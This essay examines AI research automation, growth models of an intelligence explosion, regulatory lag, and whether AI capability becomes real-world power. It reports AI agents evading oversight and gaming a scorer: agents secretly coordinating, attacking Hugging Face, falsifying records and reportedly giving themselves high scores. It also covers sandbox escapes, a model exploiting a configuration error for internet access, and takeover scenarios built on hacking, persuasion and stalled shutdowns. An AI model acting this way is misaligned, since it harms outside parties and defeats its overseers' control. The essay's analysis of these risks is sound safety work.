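### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. If L is the amount of research labour, a common form of the model is

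dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent β sets how quickly further gains get harder to find. When β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. This is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

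Now suppose AI does all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this case with a fixed stock of chips and assumes that research labour is proportional to the quality of the software. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β compares the two effects. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

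Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If r is 0.8, they take about 13.8 and 15.8 months. With r at 1.2, an endless series of doublings takes only about 93 months in total, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency in less than eight years. No real technology could do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Still, it gives a precise version of Good's intelligence explosion. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in this model progress could slow down even if AI took over all of the research.

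### Estimates of r

While progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, the boundary value.

Other data would give a much lower or higher r. The estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, r would be about 0.4 or 2.1 respectively. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges also fell on both sides of 1. They warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect.

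Eth and Davidson (2025) draw a firmer conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that such formal models make guesses look like evidence, pointing out that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The criticism seems fair. The models help identify which quantities matter, but nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

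### Computing power and experiments

Automated AI researchers would need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

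One estimate puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. If an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes, doubling research labour without adding chips raises total research effort by only about 26%, and an r of 1 behaves like an r of about one third. This rough calculation is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, and better researchers might need fewer of them. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

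Training compute could be another limit. Many past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones, so new algorithms might achieve little until companies have the chips to use them. But researchers may have found that kind of algorithm because companies were building ever larger models, and they might have looked for a different kind if the supply of chips had been fixed.

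Progress could also speed up and then stall. If training had two steps that each made up half the cost, and AI could improve only one, making that step free would only halve the total. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches.

METR's investigators looked for such limits inside Anthropic and, The Indian Express reports, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This counts against the more pessimistic calculations above. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most relevant evidence.

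### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and none of it is fully autonomous.

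All of these figures are self-reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. The rise since February is too large for modest rating errors to explain. But the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes, and Claude could lead many tasks that were never delaying anyone.

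Code output can also overstate how much research has sped up. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But coding is only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and became instant, the researcher would get only twice as much done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code became the new bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree.

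### Speeding up and self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human labour and chips stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that if r is 1, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating.

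They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. The survey is also self-reported, and the paper says fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below 15%. But the return on the newest models could be much higher than the average since early 2025. In a METR note from July 2026, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

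In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

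By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR reached its own conclusions, so this is better evidence than a company announcement, but Anthropic supplied the data and the scores.

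Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The new answers came from informal polls and interviews, so they deserve the same caution. Staff probably overestimate the gain considerably. If they were 12 times as productive while models improved only twice as fast, something else must have been holding progress back.

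Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic's August claim of less than a twofold speed-up now looks out of date, and it may have been wrong at the time. But METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues. Research can become twice as fast and then stay at that speed, and Anthropic has always added chips and staff as it made progress.

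### How many doublings fit into a law

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, start 40 months later, in December 2027. The National Law Review reported the postponement of these duties in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If time horizons, the length of tasks that models can do, double every four months, which is close to METR's figure of 131 days, they would double ten times in those 40 months. Models could then do tasks about a thousand times as long as in August 2024.

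The multiple depends a lot on the doubling time. METR's older figure of seven months gives roughly a 50-fold increase, and the 89-day figure gives about a 13,000-fold increase. At any of these rates, lawmakers who write rules for the systems they know will end up regulating very different ones.

Law may still be able to keep up with AI. A duty to show that a system is safe before release can apply however long the system's time horizon, although a longer horizon makes the duty harder to meet and to check. Some of the EU AI Act's rules also applied much sooner than others, and those for general-purpose models started in August 2025.

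The wait was also partly a political choice. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the postponement became law eight months later. The EU can evidently change its AI law in about two doublings, at least when the change gives companies more time.

The earlier example with r shows a different difficulty for lawmakers. A legislature that waited to see whether progress was accelerating would learn very little while it still had time to act. In the first 40 months, r at 1.2 produces four doublings of algorithmic efficiency and r at 0.8 produces almost three. In the next 40 months, they produce about ten and two, respectively. These doublings don't translate directly into time horizons.

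The starting speed matters even more in the short run. Forethought treats it as a separate parameter because progress might jump as soon as AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took four months instead of 12, the equation with r at 1.2 would reach infinity, which is impossible in reality, after 31 months. That is nine months before a wait as long as the EU's would end.

### Faster kinds of rule

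Legislatures can write the general duty into law and leave the numbers and technical details to a regulator. The AI Act already lets the Commission update the level of training compute above which stricter duties for general-purpose models apply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. That wait is still about one doubling, plus however long the drafting takes. Delegated standards can also be slow. The Commission gave the late arrival of technical standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

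Emergency powers can work within days. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash. It could act this quickly because it already had the legal authority, knew which airlines flew the aircraft and could see that something had gone badly wrong. Without similar preparation, an emergency order about AI could easily come too late or reach the wrong companies. Nor can an order recall a model that somebody has already copied. Emergency powers also carry risks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions.

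Using existing laws is sometimes faster than waiting for new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Those communities didn't need an AI law. If AI progress continues to depend on more chips, ordinary decisions about land and electricity could slow it considerably, though people usually make such decisions for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

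All the faster kinds of rule depend on timely information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At four months per doubling, almost a full doubling had passed before the public learned that the models might have crossed the threshold.

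Regulators who look only at released models would notice even later, because the models behind the recent acceleration are mostly unreleased. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy disclosures that companies make voluntarily, and argues for transparency measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether oversight keeps pace with automation.

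Anthropic's September figures are an early example of what regular reporting might reveal. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety work. Each week, its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

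## Whether greater intelligence becomes power over the world

The most capable models run in data centres that people own, staff and can switch off. A sudden jump in a model's ability would not by itself give it a bank account, a legal identity or a body. Researchers disagree about how long the lack of these would hold back a superintelligence that sought more control than people had given it.

### What power takes besides ability

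A capable system can do little without access, meaning the accounts, connections and permissions that let it act outside its own machine. It also needs resources, chiefly money and chips, and people or machines to do physical work such as moving goods and repairing servers. People have to cooperate with its plans or at least not obstruct them. Finally, it needs time for trial and error, because a plan that seems sound often fails the first time for mundane reasons.

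Much of the disagreement is about how easily an AI system could use one resource or skill to make up for lacking another. For example, it could use money to hire people for physical work, or persuade a clerk to grant it access. If such exchanges are easy, a system that excelled at hacking or persuasion could acquire everything else, and guarding any single resource would only delay it. If they are hard, a system could not dominate unless a bank's identity checks, a cloud provider's billing department and an army's chain of command all failed.

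Time may be the hardest limit for greater intelligence to overcome. Thinking faster does not shorten a one-year drug trial or make concrete set sooner. Simulation can replace some experiments, though, and Christiano told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it. His claim is most plausible for software, because robots that work well in simulation often fail in the real world.

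### The case that intelligence brings power

MIRI argues that human scientific ability has transformed the world even though evolution did not shape brains for science and people are poor at some of its basic skills, such as mental arithmetic. A system without those handicaps, it reasons, should be able to change the world much more. MIRI also expects the change to be abrupt, as it was in Go.

This is a good argument that a superintelligence could invent powerful things, but we can infer less from it about who would control them. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb depended on the government for uranium, factories and money, and they did not decide how the bomb was used. Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman about its use against Japan in July 1945, but their petition changed nothing. MIRI could fairly answer that the physicists never tried to seize the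 bomb, and that they did not surpass the officials and generals in intelligence the way a superintelligence would.

In his Toronto lectures, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks AI could have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he described an AI that takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, so that its power snowballs.

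Human allies matter a great deal in this account. In the second lecture, Christiano said that an AI system could play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI had gone wrong or whether officials or companies were abusing it. "It's going to be very unclear what is happening," he said. Engineers, police and power companies have to carry out a shutdown order, so doubt about who is at fault could be enough to stall it.

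People may also give AI systems access without being tricked. BetaKit reports Christiano as saying that refusing to use powerful AI carries its own risks when rival companies and countries are using it. If a bank put an AI system in charge of payments, for example, the system would have access without breaking in.

The argument that greater intelligence becomes power is weakest where it assumes that a small gain in control leads to larger ones. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi accepts this step but suspects that many people don't. He argues that when a task is hard enough, a system's best option is to take over the grading, and that it might then compromise the whole company to protect what it had gained. But he also lists ways the process could stop early. The system might collect its reward and pursue nothing further, it might judge the risk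 too high, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

Each stage also brings new opponents. A system that controls a company's computers has beaten the company's security staff. To control the company itself, it would have to keep employees, banks, suppliers and auditors doing their jobs, and many of them would notice if the instructions became strange. Christiano's argument holds only if the system's abilities grow faster than this resistance. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but nobody has observed it.

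### The case that power comes from tools and institutions

Modern people have much the same brains as people 50,000 years ago, but accumulated knowledge, machines and organisations let them fly, cure infections and move money across the world in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* to argue that talk of "superintelligence" merges capability with power. They think safety work should concentrate on stopping AI systems from gaining power, which leaves developers free to make them more capable.

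In a presentation of this work, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that "most tasks aren't like chess". A machine that calculates more will keep getting better at chess. They think the limits in writing lie in the task itself, and a reader may gain little from prose beyond a certain quality. Medical research is limited by missing knowledge, much of which has to come from experiments on living bodies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use radiology to show that institutions do not automatically adopt a capable system. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say this does not seem to be because of any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. The example is good evidence that hospitals change slowly,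 but because no radiology software was trying to take a radiologist's job, it is weak evidence about a system that seeks power.

The critics' best answer is that the comparison with early humans holds brains constant, so it can't show what better brains would do. Comparing species suggests that intelligence does lead to power. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to invent tools, yet humans now decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. Intelligence produced the tools and institutions in the first place, which is close to MIRI's point about science.

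Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that no single human produced them either. A brilliant person raised without language or teachers would be nearly helpless, and most inventions took many people many generations. This helps explain why human power grew slowly, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, because AI systems don't have to start from nothing. They learn from humanity's written knowledge and can operate much of its software once they have access.

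An AI system's power depends on things outside it, which people can withhold. This argument works best as a case for guarding access to those things, and its proponents use it in roughly that way. But withholding is less likely to work against a system that is good at getting past guards, which is why Christiano puts hacking and persuasion near the start of his account.

"AI as Normal Technology" warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. It recommends protecting institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets instead, and spreading AI widely enough that shocks come gradually. Critics who expect an AI system to dominate within months see little use in a defence that takes years to build.

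### Why armies mostly obey civilians

Almost every government has an army that could remove it by force. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the political scientist Samuel Finer thought it strange that armies, with their weapons, discipline and superior organisation, ever obey civilians. Yet most armies obey most of the time. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half failed.

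Finer observed that soldiers lack the skills to run a complex society and that other people don't accept their right to rule. Armies also depend on taxes that civilians collect, and an officer planning a coup can't be sure that other officers will follow. In February 1981 about 200 armed Civil Guards seized the Spanish parliament, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night in uniform and told the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Most commanders didn't join the coup, and the rebels surrendered the next day.

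This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The party with the guns lost because its power depended on thousands of people cooperating, each of whom could refuse and was guessing what the others would do. Under those conditions, a weaker party can restrain a much stronger one for centuries.

How much of this would apply to AI depends on the restraint in question. A superintelligence might be very good at running a complex society, which would remove one of Finer's weaknesses. Its copies would not have families in the cities they were ordered to attack. If they shared the same training and goals, they might follow one another far more readily than Spanish officers did. People could try to recreate some of the old safeguards, such as by having models from different developers monitor each other or by requiring several people to approve dangerous actions. A lack of legitimacy could still matter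 as long as the system needed human staff.

### How a small Spanish force helped topple the Aztec state

Kokotajlo has used the Spanish conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later, he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people.

Cortés's Indigenous allies did most of the fighting against the Aztecs. The Aztec empire took tribute from many resentful subjects, and the neighbouring state of Tlaxcala had resisted it for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and then joined them. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers. Cortés knew whom to approach partly because of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who became his interpreter and adviser. Smallpox, which the Spaniards had brought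 unintentionally, killed a large part of the capital's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac.

In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Tlaxcala took in the survivors, and without that shelter the expedition would probably have ended. A takeover can therefore succeed after a failed first attempt if somebody helps the attackers recover. Likewise, a defender who cuts off one AI system would want to know who else might host a copy.

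Both sides in the modern argument can cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Steel, horses and ships can explain the Spaniards' advantage without assuming they were more intelligent than the Aztecs, which fits the view that power comes from tools and institutions. But the Spaniards were also a small group that turned a limited advantage into control of a large state by exploiting divisions among their enemies, much as Christiano fears an AI would.

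The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to ally with the Spanish against the Aztecs, their old enemy. The alliance worked very well for them for a while, although power in Mexico later passed to the Spanish crown. Some people might help an AI system for equally sensible reasons. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in resilience more persuasive than it first seems, because an AI system would have fewer potential allies in a society with fewer bitter divisions.

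The comparison with Cortés fails in other ways. The Spaniards could eat local food, walk across the country and receive reinforcements by sea, whereas an AI system needs electricity, spare parts and, for now, human workers. The people it faces also built it, can study it and know the history of Cortés's conquest. But unlike the Spaniards, an AI system could copy itself.

### How persuasive AI is

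Christiano's account depends on AI systems winning people over. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured part of that ability in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging written messages with a person or an AI system who tried to change their mind. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

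The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
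| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

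This advantage looks much more like very fast debating than a secret understanding of the human mind. That is somewhat comforting, and it suggests a rule that a messaging platform could enforce, such as a limit on how fast and how much an automated account can write. But AI systems also have this speed outside the laboratory, so the advantage is not just an artefact of the experiment.

The last experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, which probably suited them less than speaking.

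Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donations come closest to testing this, but giving a few pence of a bonus to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Read strictly, the prediction has not been refuted, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because the champions lost a contest that many people would have expected skill and preparation to decide.

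The effects faded within months. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new decision to give. An ally who takes risks for an AI system would need a much more durable conviction. Somebody who approves a payment or resets a password needs to stay convinced only for a minute, so the results raise more concern about an AI gaining access than about it winning lasting loyalty.

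Participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, whereas most people can close a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks may keep an AI system from reaching the people it is trying to persuade. They also say power might go to the companies that supply persuasive systems, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. In that case, AI persuasion would increase some people's power over others long before any AI system had goals of its own.

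### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows more directly how AI systems can turn capability into access. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, isolated from one another, on hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by staff of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

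Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and they tended to help their peers.

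Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Officers who plan a coup can't count on that kind of agreement, so this is worrying evidence that copies of similar models may not restrain one another as soldiers do. The agents' coordination was still far from perfect, since they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

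The agents had also badly misjudged the situation. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have passed the test, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of them broke into a company to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up. They could not submit an answer, see the result and try again, and without that feedback they applied their technical skill to the wrong problem. A more capable system might have found a safe way to test its belief.

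Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had started using their main message board on 8 July, twelve days before OpenAI made the connection.

Luck seems to have helped end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity dropped, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, so ordinary security also helped, but we can't say it was the only cause.

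The trouble inside OpenAI continued after that date. El Diario de Sonora reports Christiano's account that agents effectively took control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and began giving themselves high scores. METR and Redwood did not examine that later stage. OpenAI supplied the data for their investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Their broad account is well supported by more than a thousand transcripts, but some of the exact counts may be inaccurate.

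Christiano considers the incident close to the early course of a takeover attempt, but with two main steps missing, since the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. In the transcripts investigators examined, agents that tried to falsify records of their actions were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and their stated reasoning never mentioned fooling people. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano calls the harm from this and similar events "very small-scale", but says much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might cause irreversible harm.

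The agents lacked resources as well as a motive. They had gained access, but they ran mostly on OpenAI's chips and stopped when their runs ended. They controlled no machinery, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they recruited any people. OpenAI could still pause some of its training afterwards, and did. A system with the ambition Christiano describes would have needed somewhere else to run before the company noticed, and people willing to keep it running there.

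## Rules that apply once a system reaches a dangerous capability

An AI system needs access, money and human helpers before its abilities give it much power, and it usually gets the abilities first. A rule that takes effect at a set level of ability can therefore apply while people still control the other things the system needs. AI companies have written such rules for themselves since 2023, and a few governments now require companies to follow them.

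These rules work in four steps. Someone defines a threshold, and someone tests new systems against it. If a system crosses the threshold, its developer acquires a duty, such as adding safeguards or stopping work, and someone enforces that duty. In 2026 OpenAI applied these steps to its GPT-6 Astra model at the highest level in its rules.

### How each step can fail

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it opens a route without precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without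 human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

A company's framework can omit an ability that later turns out to matter. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and, in OpenAI's view, mostly needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. About a year later, AI changed people's minds more effectively than elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and no threshold in the framework covers that result.

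Thresholds can also be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level for cybersecurity requires "automating" attacks, although a model could greatly help human hackers long before it could automate their attacks. It calls the Critical level extremely high, but Astra reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

The Critical level for self-improvement has a different problem. A company that relied on the second of its two tests would learn that a model had crossed the threshold after much of the acceleration the threshold was meant to catch. A model meets the first test if it is a superhuman research scientist. It meets the second if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this would have taken at the 2024 rate of progress, and if that speed is sustained for several months. Four months at that speed would bring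 as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 rate.

Testing shows only what the testers could get out of a model, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. A model might deliberately underperform, or its score might be inflated because it saw the questions in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Building the new version was good practice, but testing a dangerous ability requires the model to use it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also taking a hacking test.

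At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI decides what that standard is, and the framework gives examples only for the High level. Another clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

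Enforcement is the weakest step, because OpenAI enforces its own framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them, but no one outside OpenAI can.

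### What the threshold changed in August

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was cautious, since OpenAI took another 25 days to conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's defences and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

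OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls rather than halting all development. It could argue that those controls were the Critical standard its framework called for. But in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Two weeks later, the company judged Astra by the old thresholds. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the company against during the most important weeks.

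OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. The order of events helps show which measures each led to. Right after the attack, before it had any worrying results from Astra, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later described its two-week pause in reinforcement learning as a response to the attack. The Astra results led to narrower measures, including monitoring every use of the model with tools and applying the strictest security to any work involving it.

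The attack seems to have caused most of the pause, while the written rule caused the extra safeguards. The rule might have forced a pause even without the attack, but we can't tell from this case.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

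OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. It considered the remaining risk low enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. This shows how much safety depends on OpenAI's other protections, which include scanning conversations and blocking suspicious accounts. It doesn't estimate the actual risk, because it leaves out those protections and real attempts are not independent.

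### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it did not announce this until 23 October.

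During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out harder routes.

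The model's behaviour prompted this pause, and OpenAI chose how long it lasted. None of the company's capability thresholds required it. AI companies were under increased scrutiny after a summer of security failures, and that pressure may also have influenced the decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

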